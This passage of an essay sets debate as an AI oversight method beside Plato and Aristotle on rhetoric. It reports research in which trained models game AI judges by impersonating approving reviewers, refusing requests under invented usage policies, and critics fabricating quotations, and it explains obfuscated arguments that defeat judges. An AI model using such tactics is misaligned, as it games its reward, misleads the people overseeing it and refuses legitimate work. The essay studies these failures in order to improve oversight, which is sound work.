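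The models had about seven billion parameters each and are now several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date. Evaluators with an hour per question might also have done better. But the problem also occurs with AI judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small AI judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the resulting models also scored very well with the larger judge. Liu and colleagues found that these models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add their own assessment that the refusal was appropriate. One small model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The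 researchers had already added a rule to the judges' instructions to guard against such outputs.

### Kenton and colleagues' experiment

The most direct test so far of whether an opponent can prevent this is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), published by a Google DeepMind team in August 2026. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure.

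The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stayed frozen, meaning that it did not learn during the experiment. On its own it solved 66.7% of the held-out problems, the ones that the experimenters kept out of training. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The experiment compared three kinds of training:

- In the baseline, a proposer, which Kenton and colleagues call the generator, wrote a solution, and the judge read it and decided whether the final answer was correct.
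- In debate, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge decided.
- In the third version, a program checked the answer against the key and no judge took part. This gave an approximate upper limit on what the other two could achieve.

The judge ruled eight times on each exchange, and the proposer's reward was its share of the votes. If the proposer won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. In the first two versions, the experimenters used the answer key only to measure the results.

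To track the judge's accuracy, they treated it as a classifier and computed the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of them and 9 of the wrong ones is right 84% of the time and has an MCC of 0.61. If it later accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, it is still right 72% of the time, but its MCC falls to 0.20. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking.

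In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The share of problems the model solved rose, peaked and then declined. The team read the solutions and found that the model had started adding commentary in the voice of the judge or a critic, as if someone had already approved the solution. This appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The model also used authoritative language and sometimes wrote that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

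Under debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy after the peak. The impersonation did not appear, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. At its peak, the model solved 72.6% of held-out problems with baseline training, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, and the figures come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

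They consider the stability more important than the higher peak, which seems right, because a developer without an answer key couldn't find the peak and would keep training as the baseline's reward climbed. Some of the stability may come from the training setup, though. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so the model had less opportunity to discover the judge's weaknesses.

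The model's skill at winning the judge's approval carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at mathematics. When it trained on the answer key, it scored much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. This gap was much smaller with an AI judge, and it stayed smaller when the team used only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on every question, while mathematical skill is specific to the question. Gorgias recommended rhetoric on similar grounds, because it was a single art that worked on any subject.

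The reward also overrode the models' instructions. The standard instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because it earned nothing when the judge accepted a solution. It then behaved like a critic told to attack. The effect could also be beneficial, as when proposers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and reached a peak accuracy similar to that of the others. Plato says that no private tutor can hold out against the public's praise and blame, and the written instructions likewise failed to hold out against the judge's rewards.

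### When the critic flatters

Kenton and colleagues obtained these results only after they had limited the length of the critic's replies. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the replies grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and the game stabilized. They think debate training without such measures probably leads to judge hacking.

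The critic behaved worse when the experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then fabricated quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capitals. Allowing the proposer one rebuttal recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to the standard judge's accuracy without a rebuttal. With the standard judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals did not change verdicts.

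Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found the same problem in a similar experiment. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated the harder questions from a standard competition mathematics set, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. In the longer version of the game, the proposer offered a solution, the critic replied, the proposer answered, and the critic spoke last. After about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Often the critic agreed with the solution in its first reply, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. With the 30B model as the judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

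Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy was between that of a proposer with no opponent and that of one trained on the answer key. This was possible partly because Wells and colleagues compared each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem, so a correct solution did not have to win often. If a judge rejects 90% of correct solutions and 99% of wrong ones, a correct solution still wins ten times as often as a wrong one, so training still favours it.

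Under debate, the judge stayed accurate in Kenton and colleagues' experiment but got worse in Wells and colleagues'. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had already mastered most of its problems before training, so it had little mathematics left to learn. The length limits may also matter, since Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words, while Kenton and colleagues allowed at most 150 words. Wells and colleagues present their results, from one random seed and one set of questions, as an illustration. They also say they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the proposer working alone.

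In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's behaviour matters mainly through its effect on the proposer. They keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment, as Irving and colleagues suggested. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth, though a prosecutor seems closer, since the critic attacks. On this view, a lying critic is acceptable if it leads to honest solutions. They admit that the critic's use of capitals and demands for a verdict fell short of even that ideal.

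Socrates' remark to Callicles suggests a difficulty with this plan. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the proposer and the critic are the same model. A developer can discard the critic's speeches, but the model that answers users has still practised bluffing a judge. It may bluff only when given the critic's instructions. Kenton and colleagues measured mathematical accuracy and left the effect of debate training on deception and flattery to future work.

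It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two roles must train together, because fixed critics did no better than the baseline in their preliminary runs. But in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides. They approximated training by generating many answers and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. If this also holds for full training, a developer could benefit from a critic without teaching it to exploit the judge.

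### The doctor before the children

Near the end of the *Gorgias*, Callicles advises Socrates to serve the city's wants, and warns that otherwise some scoundrel will drag him into court. Socrates expects this, and says he would be like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children (Plato, 521e). The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and gives them bitter drinks, while the cook has always given them plenty of nice things. The doctor can answer only, "All this I did, my boys, for your health", and the children shout him down (Plato, 522a). Plato wrote this after an Athenian jury had condemned Socrates.

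The children hear both the cook and the doctor at the trial, but they still reach the wrong verdict. The cook has not lied. The doctor did cut and burn the children, as his own defence confirms, so a rule against false statements would not have saved him. He needs to show them that the treatment does them good, which they cannot check during the trial, although they can check that the medicine is bitter.

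Kenton and colleagues came close to the doctor's situation when they trained a critic with the answer key against a fixed proposer. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for classifying them, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

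A judge may therefore need some minimum ability before an opponent is any help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a threshold of capability. It is doubtful that this threshold is one of general skill, since Elasky and colleagues found in their earlier paper that a judge's raw ability did not predict where debate would help. They attributed debate's success partly to judges that checked the critic's claims, which the children cannot do. Kenton and colleagues found that a weakened judge did better when the accused could reply, but when the doctor replies, the children only get angrier.

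The kind of rivalry matters as well. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. They hoped that a correct solution would expose a wrong one beside it, but the model learned to exploit the judge faster than it had without a rival. Neither solution contained a criticism of the other. Athenian orators competed for the Assembly's votes in a similar way, and Plato thought this made the orators worse.

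A critic is more useful because it can point to a mistake, but it improves the training only if the judge, after hearing both sides, is more likely to reward a correct answer than a wrong one. The difference can be small, as it was for Wells and colleagues' judge. With the children as judges, a quack who prescribed sweets and cured nobody would be more likely to be rewarded than a good doctor.

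## Aristotle's claim that truth is naturally stronger

In the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that truth and justice are naturally stronger than their opposites, so when a court decides wrongly, the speakers who argued for the right side are to blame. The proposal to train AI by debate depends on a related belief, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Each belief can be interpreted in several ways, some much easier to defend than others.

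### What Aristotle says

Aristotle makes the claim in pieces while explaining why rhetoric is worth learning (1355a14–38). In W. Rhys Roberts's translation, people "have a sufficient natural instinct for what is true" and usually arrive at it. True and just things "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites". Aristotle then advises speakers to practise arguing both sides of a question, so that they see the facts clearly and can answer unfair arguments. But he adds that the facts do not support both sides equally well, and that what is true and better is "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in".

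Aristotle concedes that some people cannot be taught, even by a speaker with exact knowledge. To persuade them, a speaker has to start from beliefs that everyone shares. The doctor in Plato's *Gorgias* told the children that he had hurt them for the sake of their health, which they doubted. Aristotle would have had him start from something they knew, for example that a splinter hurts more while it is coming out and then stops.

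Aristotle had doubts about Athenian courts. Earlier in the same chapter he complains that friendship, hatred and self-interest often keep jurors from seeing the truth, and that jurors deciding other people's affairs tend to give in to a speaker instead of judging. These complaints are consistent with his claim that truth is *naturally* stronger, because in his physics something can be kept from doing what it naturally does, as when a shelf stops a stone from falling.

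### Three meanings

One meaning is that, in actual trials and assemblies, the side that is right wins more often than it loses. Aristotle's word "usually" suggests this reading, but he gives no count of verdicts, and nobody could now make one for Athens.

The claim could also mean that when both sides speak equally well, the true side is more likely to win. Aristotle's remark about blame assumes something like this, because it is fair to blame a losing speaker only if a competent one would probably have won. The remark also makes the claim hard to refute, since anyone who infers from a defeat that the speaker was poor can explain away every defeat. A real test therefore needs a measure of skill that does not depend on who won. Debate between copies of one AI model comes close to providing one, although a model could still be better at arguing for truths than for falsehoods, or the reverse.

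On the most modest reading, Aristotle means that the facts offer more and better support for a true claim than for a false one, whether or not an audience notices. The phrase "easier to prove" fits this reading well, but "easier to believe in" does not, because it describes the effect on listeners.

These claims are independent. If honest litigants could usually afford the better speechwriter, truth would win most trials without being any stronger. If liars practised more than honest litigants, truth could lose most trials and still win when the speakers were equally skilled. A jury might also ignore excellent grounds.

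### What scholars make of it

Thorp writes in *Aristotle's Rhetorodicy* (2012) that commentators have paid surprisingly little attention to this passage. E. M. Cope's 1877 edition has a long note on the sentence about truth prevailing, but it is about whether one Greek pronoun begins with an *h* sound. George Kennedy's history of Greek rhetoric weakens the claim to the statement that arguing both sides "sometimes demonstrates the true nature of a case". Thorp names four scholars who saw that the passage raised larger questions.

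One of the four is Robert Wardy, who wrote the essay "Mighty Is the Truth and It Shall Prevail?". Thorp reports that Wardy takes the claim seriously and asks whether Aristotle's later advice on method is consistent with it. The worry is reasonable, since the second book of the *Rhetoric* includes a chapter on constructing arguments that only appear to prove something. Aristotle could reply that a speaker has to recognize such arguments in order to expose them. This would justify teaching rhetoric, but it would not show that an argument will lose once it is exposed.

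Thorp asks instead why Aristotle might have believed the claim. He thinks Aristotle had contests in mind, in which each side criticizes the other and the audience learns more as the argument goes on. Display speeches, such as funeral orations, would not qualify because normally nobody answers them. Public speeches also concern what to do and what is just, and Aristotle thinks such questions do not allow exact answers. Thorp says people have to judge these questions by what seems true, because they have no separate access to what is true. A debate has a good chance of producing a clear verdict about what seems true.

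Thorp then suggests that Aristotle may have slipped from "A rhetorical debate will discover the likely truth" to "A rhetorical debate will likely discover the truth". He leaves the inference for others to assess, and it looks invalid. An Athenian assembly debating slavery could have reliably found what seemed true to slave-owners and still been wrong. The inference needs the premise that what seems true usually is true. Larry Arnhart, another of Thorp's four, supplied such a premise by noting that Aristotle regarded common opinions as broadly true. That premise is more plausible for everyday matters than for questions on which the audience has no opinion or shares a mistake.

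A livelier dispute concerns a sentence a few lines earlier (1355a5–6), where Aristotle says that we are most convinced when we think that something has been demonstrated. Christof Rapp takes this to mean that the most effective way to convince people is to give them what they take to be a demonstration. Dow (2024), in *Pistis and Apodeixis*, takes it to mean that people regard a belief as best grounded when they think someone has demonstrated it. Dow argues that Rapp's reading makes the claim doubtful, since Aristotle himself says that the speaker's character may be almost the most effective means of persuasion and that exact knowledge fails to convince some audiences. Dow adds that if Aristotle meant only that demonstrations are the most effective tool, his conclusion that every means of convincing people is a kind of demonstration would not follow.

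Dow's reading of that sentence is more convincing, though he says it cannot settle what Aristotle's whole project was. If he is right, the claim that truth wins loses an important support. Aristotle would be recommending argument because it gives listeners good reasons, while leaving open whether it beats charm or slander.

Dow (2010), in *Aristotle on the Centrality of Proof to Rhetoric*, develops this view. A speaker exercises the art of rhetoric only by giving listeners proper grounds for conviction, meaning considerations that they can accept and that would support the conclusion if true. A speaker can do this even for a hopeless case, as long as there is something to be said for it, and can leave out far weightier considerations on the other side. On this view, a good orator gives listeners justification but not necessarily true beliefs, so an opponent has to supply the missing considerations.

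According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), Aristotle also uses the claim to answer critics who feared that wicked people would misuse rhetoric. He plays down the risk by saying that it is easier to convince people of what is just and good. This reassurance holds only if truth wins at least between equally matched speakers, which requires audiences to respond to its better grounds.

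### Asymmetric weapons

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, drew a similar distinction in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for both sides, as a gun does, and asymmetric if it works better for the side that is right. Logical debate is his example of an asymmetric weapon. He argues that violence, documentaries and rhetoric are symmetric, because Martin Luther King and Hitler could both move a crowd. A movement that relies on them should expect to win about half the time, and only "by coincidence".

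Alexander's division differs from Aristotle's, since Aristotle counts argument as the central part of rhetoric, but they agree that argument is the part that favours the truth. Alexander limits his claim to ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and admits that such conditions may never occur. His minimum standards for a real debate include two people who chose to take part, respect each other, accept that they might be wrong, and have no audience cheering for clever replies. Athenian trials met almost none of these standards, and AI debaters do not meet them either, because training rewards them for winning.

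Alexander also expressed doubts. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an older essay he reposted on Slate Star Codex, describes how he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. Velikovsky convinced him, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander concluded that if false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they sound and accept what the experts think. His experience counts against the idea that hearing both sides is enough, because he heard several rounds from each and stopped going back and forth when he noticed that other cranks were just as convincing and contradicted one another.

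Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) raises the more troubling possibility that the asymmetry sometimes favours the wrong side. Alexander was responding to *The Secret of Our Success*, a book on cultural evolution that describes traditions that work although nobody who follows them can say why. In a debate over such a custom, a reformer can offer arguments for dropping it, while its defender can appeal only to habit. LessWrong's page on the term, *asymmetric weapons*, credits Davis Kingsley with the same warning.

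### A small model

A formula, meant only as an illustration, makes these possibilities easier to compare. The numbers below are invented unless they come from a named experiment.

log-odds that the true side wins = *t* + *b* × (skill of the true side − skill of the false side)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means an even chance, a positive value means the true side is more likely to win, and a value of *x* means a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The truth advantage, *t*, is whatever help the true side gets from being right when both sides are equally skilled. The number *b* measures how strongly the judge responds to skill.

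Suppose *t* = 0.8 and *b* = 1. The true side wins 69% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled. If the liar is one unit more skilled, the log-odds fall to −0.2 and the true side wins only 45% of the time. The liar needs a skill advantage of *t*/*b*, or 0.8 units, to make the contest even. If skill influences the judge twice as much (*b* = 2), an advantage of 0.4 units is enough.

| Claim | What it requires in the model |
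|---|---|
| Truth usually wins | An average chance above 50% in the contests that actually happen |
| Truth wins between equals | *t* above 0 |
| Truth has better grounds | Nothing about *t*, since the judge may ignore the grounds |
| The weapon is symmetric | *t* equal to 0 |
| The asymmetry runs the wrong way | *t* below 0 |

Irving and colleagues conjecture that *t* is above zero when two strong debaters face a human judge. For training, a small positive value can be enough in principle. Suppose two equally skilled agents choose their own answers, and each wins half the time when both tell the truth or both lie. If *t* = 0.8, an agent facing a liar wins 69% of the time by telling the truth and 50% by lying. Against a truthful opponent, it wins 50% of the time by telling the truth and 31% by lying. Telling the truth raises its chance of winning by 19 percentage points in either case, so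 training pushes both agents towards it.

With *t* = 0.1 the gain is only 2.5 points. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 1,600 debates, compared with about 28 for the 19-point gain. Alexander similarly describes truth as a weak signal that becomes clear when many people average their readings. A majority of 1,001 independent verdicts, each with a 52.5% chance of being right, is right about 94% of the time, but adding judges does not remove errors that they all share.

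The proposer-and-critic games that Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues used behave differently, because the critic is on the true side whenever the answer is wrong. If *d* is the proposer's skill minus the critic's, the two cases are:

- log-odds that a correct answer wins = *t* + *bd*
- log-odds that a wrong answer wins = −*t* + *bd*

The difference between the two is 2*t*, however skilled the critic is. The judge in the earlier example, which rejects 90% of correct answers and 99% of wrong ones, therefore has a truth advantage *t* of about 1.2.

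Training can still fail if the critic is much stronger than the proposer. If it is six units stronger and *t* is 0.8, a correct answer wins about one debate in 180 and a wrong one about one in 900. Correct answers still win about five times as often, but most groups of eight attempts would contain no wins, so the proposer would have almost nothing to learn from.

A single *t* also hides differences between questions. If *t* is 0.8 on four-fifths of questions and −0.8 on the rest, the true side wins 61% of all debates. But a model that can tell the two kinds apart will learn to be truthful on the first and lie on the second. A developer needs *t* to be positive on every kind of question the model can recognize, and an average cannot show that. *t* can also change during training, because a model can learn the judge's weaknesses, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' baseline.

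### Arguments too long to check

A liar can also deliberately push the truth advantage towards zero by choosing an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a liar defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. The conclusion follows only if every step is true, and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows for other reasons that the conclusion is wrong, so they know some step must be wrong too, but they have no idea which. The judge has time to examine one step. Whichever step the honest debater picks has a 1% chance of being the false one. The other 99% of the time, the judge finds the step sound, and the honest debater seems to have made a baseless accusation.

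Suppose the roles are reversed. The honest debater gives a sound argument of 100 steps, and the liar claims that one of them is false but can't say which. The judge checks a step and finds it sound. To the judge, the two situations look almost identical. A judge who started with even odds that the argument was flawed should put the chance of a flaw at 49.7% after one successful check, 47% after ten, and 33% after fifty. The judge can be sure only after checking all 100 steps.

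The prime-counting debate avoided this problem because Bob could work out both of Alice's counts and see which was false. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, the guarantee shrinks to roughly the questions whose whole argument a debater could write out for a judge to check, a class complexity theorists call MA.

A liar does not need luck to find such an argument. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The liar can split each claim again in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. Two rounds give four claims, one of which is false. Seven rounds give 128, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false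 one.

A judge might reasonably distrust some such arguments because they rely on a famously hard problem. For example, mathematicians know that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A liar could claim that it has no prime factor below some well-chosen number and none above it either. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but would have to help factor the number to say which.

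Obfuscated arguments about ordinary subjects may be harder to recognize. In 2020, researchers had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics, and revised the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a loophole. They fixed several loopholes, including evasive answers and shifting definitions, but found no fix for obfuscated arguments. They could construct one for every physics question they studied, and saw no feature that reliably distinguished these from honest arguments, which were often long too. This evidence came from a small group of practised debaters, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

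The obvious remedy is for the honest debater to tell the judge that the opponent's argument is of this kind, and sometimes that will work. But a physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have gone wrong before, and it is hard to justify that intuition to someone who has never solved a physics problem. Another remedy is to make both sides write out their complete arguments at the start. Every step is then open to inspection, but this works only for short arguments.

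Aristotle says that rhetoric addresses people who cannot follow a long chain of reasoning, so its arguments should have few steps and leave out what the audience can supply (1357a). This limit protected Athenian jurors from hundred-step deceptions, but it also meant that nobody could prove to them a truth that needed a hundred steps. AI debate is supposed to settle questions that require such long arguments.

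The obfuscated argument also shows that the claim about better grounds guarantees little. The facts favour the honest side, since one of the liar's steps is false. But a sensible listener would accept each step, and the conclusion would follow if all of them were true. The liar's argument therefore seems to give the judge what Dow calls proper grounds for conviction.

### Putting a probability on every step

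Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a way round the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They change what the second debater has to do. In outline, one round goes as follows:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each smaller claim.
3. The prover picks one of these and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
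4. The debate continues on that smaller claim, until it is simple enough for the judge to decide.

In the hundred-step example, the estimator no longer has to find the false step. It can say that each step is 99% likely and that the conclusion is false. To exploit this, the liar has to point out a step where the estimate is wrong, which is impossible without knowing where the flaw is. Neither debater knows that, and their ignorance no longer helps only the liar.

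Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent. Under earlier rules, the honest debater could be forced to solve an impossible problem. The proof assumes stability, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't make a large difference to the main claim.

An argument that needs every step to be true, such as a long mathematical proof, badly violates this assumption. Suppose the prover is honest and all hundred steps are true, but the estimator gives each one a probability of 99%. The prover can hardly show that 99% is too low, yet if the doubts are independent, they reduce the probability of the conclusion to 37%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that survives small doubts, such as one that rests on several separate lines of evidence. For example, the dates of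 meteorites, lunar rocks and ancient minerals would all have to be wrong to undermine the claim that the Earth is billions of years old.

The assumption seems a reasonable restriction, because people are also right to distrust a conclusion that depends on a hundred steps. How much it limits the result depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which varies by field. The result is also a theorem about idealized players, and it does not show whether training would lead real models to play this way. The training experiments on competition mathematics do not show this either, because their critics could read each solution in full.

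### Persuasion with and without an opponent

The equal-skill claim is easiest to test where the answer is known, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a language model debated multiple-choice questions about long stories that they could read but the judge could not. One copy had to defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Both could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Without the story or a debate, AI judges chose the right answer 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After reading a debate, AI judges chose it 76% of the time and human judges 88%. In the model above, these accuracies after debate correspond to truth advantages of about 1.2 and 2.0, if the two copies were equally skilled.

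Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive without telling them which answers were correct. One method was to generate many versions of a speech and use the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. Judges who heard the more persuasive debaters were more accurate. Since both sides improved, accuracy would not change under the formula with a fixed *t*, so the truth advantage must have grown with skill. A plausible explanation, close to Aristotle's, is that a better advocate makes fuller use of the material, and the story contained more material supporting the correct answer.

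*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Judges did better with debate than with a lone consultant arguing a randomly assigned side. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. Some of the large gain that Khan and colleagues found therefore came from showing judges parts of a story they had not read.

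Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 people talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their views on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared ways of making a model more persuasive and checked the accuracy of its factual claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and different instructions by up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or with claims that looked like them. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

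The missing opponent may explain part of the difference. As with Thorp's display speeches, no opponent answered the model in these conversations, so it could invent a statistic without penalty. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Khan and colleagues' judges could see which quotations were genuine, and their questions had a right answer in a text. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of individual claims, which can be false even when the policy they support is sound, and their participants were forming opinions on political questions that often have no agreed answer.

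Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) make a cleaner comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained some models to win debates on questions about long texts, and others, called consultants, to persuade the same kind of judge with no opponent. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but the paper found no such relationship for the consultants.

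## Character, emotion and style

When two speakers are equally skilled, whether the one defending the truth wins depends on what persuades the judge. A sound argument can persuade, but so can a confident manner, a sense of grievance or a long speech. Greek writers studied these other influences closely, and a recent experiment measured how much some of them sway people judging debates between AI models.

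### Speech as a drug

Gorgias wrote the *Encomium of Helen* to defend Helen of Troy, whom the poets blamed for leaving with Paris and so causing the Trojan War. He argues that she was blameless whether fate or the gods made her go, Paris took her by force, Paris persuaded her, or she fell in love. The claim about persuasion is surprising, since most people think that a person who gives in to a persuasive speaker shares the blame.

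He answers that persuasion is a kind of force. Speech has a tiny, invisible body, yet it can end fear, take away grief and create joy or pity. He then compares speech with drugs (section 14). Different drugs draw different fluids out of the body, and some end a disease while others end a life. Speeches likewise cause pain, delight, terror or courage, and some drug the soul with an evil persuasion.

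A drug works on patients who know nothing about it, whether or not the person giving it means well. If speech works the same way, its effect depends on the words and the listener, not on whether what the speaker says is true. Gorgias gives three examples (section 13): astronomers replace one opinion with another, a skilfully written but untruthful speech wins over a crowd, and philosophers' quick exchanges show how easily opinions change. The astronomers may be replacing a false opinion with a true one, and for good reasons, but Gorgias groups them with the dishonest speechwriter because he needs only the fact that speech changes minds.

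*Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza* (Łapiński, 2025) traces the power of speech in the *Encomium of Helen* to Gorgias's view of soul and body as a unity. On that reading, his comparison of speech to a drug would be more than a metaphor. But he ends by calling the work his plaything, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant any of it. The comparison also goes too far, because if persuasion were compulsion, nobody could blame a juror for believing an obvious lie. Unlike a body given a drug, a listener can ask for evidence.

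### Aristotle's three proofs

Aristotle agreed that speech moves people in several ways, and wanted to know how each one works. He called a means of producing conviction a *pistis*. Translators usually write "proof", although the word covers more than argument. Some proofs, such as witnesses and contracts, exist before the speech, and the speaker only has to use them. The speaker constructs the others, which Aristotle divides into three kinds (1356a), corresponding to the speaker, the listener and the subject.

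Argument persuades by proving something or seeming to. For example, a speaker warns that Dionysius wants to become a tyrant, pointing out that he has asked for a bodyguard, as Peisistratus and Theagenes did before they seized power.

Character persuades when the speech makes the speaker seem worth believing. Aristotle excludes the speaker's existing reputation, because the art of rhetoric covers only what the speech itself achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, listeners look for good sense, virtue and goodwill. A speaker without goodwill might know the best plan and keep it to himself. Aristotle thinks character counts most where certainty is impossible and opinions differ.

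Emotion persuades because it changes how people judge. A juror who feels friendly towards the accused will think he did little or no wrong, while an angry juror will think he did a great deal. Aristotle's method for arousing an emotion starts from its definition. He defines anger as a painful desire for revenge for a conspicuous slight that someone had no right to inflict on us or our friends. A speaker who wants to anger jurors must therefore make them believe that such a slight took place. Suppose a rich man slapped a poor neighbour in the marketplace, and the prosecutor describes how the rich man's friends laughed. If the description is accurate, the jurors are angry about facts that bear on the charge.

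Aristotle is less welcoming to delivery and style, which he discusses in the third book. He says that in fairness speakers should rely on the facts alone, and that delivery matters as much as it does because of the listeners' defects (1404a). He adds that nobody uses fine language to teach geometry. But he allows style a small role in all teaching, since one way of putting a thing can be clearer than another. He advises speakers to avoid language too grand for everyday subjects, because listeners notice the artifice and grow suspicious.

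Even argument can persuade without proving anything. *Rhetoric* II.24 lists ways to build arguments that only look sound. One is to treat whatever came after an event as its result, as the politician Demades did when he blamed Demosthenes' policy for all of Athens's troubles because the war came after it. Another is to describe a crime as terrible without showing that the accused committed it. Dow (2014), in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that such tricks can still belong to an art of giving listeners good grounds, because someone who falls for a fallacy wrongly believes that the premises support the conclusion. Given that belief, accepting the conclusion is reasonable, so the fallacy works like any other false premise.

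### The bent ruler

The first two chapters of the *Rhetoric* seem to contradict each other about emotion. In I.1 Aristotle complains that earlier handbooks neglect argument and concentrate on arousing prejudice, pity and anger, which have nothing to do with the facts of the case. He says that moving a juror to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. In I.2 he counts arousing emotion as one of the three proofs and promises to discuss it in detail.

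The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews more than a century of attempts to explain the apparent conflict between chapters I.1 and I.2 of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Some scholars accepted that the chapters are inconsistent and suggested a second author, an inept editor or a change in Aristotle's thinking. But I.2 refers back to what I.1 says about emotion, which suggests that Aristotle saw no conflict, unless someone else added the reference. Jürgen Sprute proposed that I.1 describes rhetoric in a well-ordered city and I.2 describes it in worse conditions. This fits Aristotle's remark that the handbook writers would have nothing to say in a state with proper rules for trials. But I.2 opens with a general definition of rhetoric and gives no sign that it applies only to badly governed cities.

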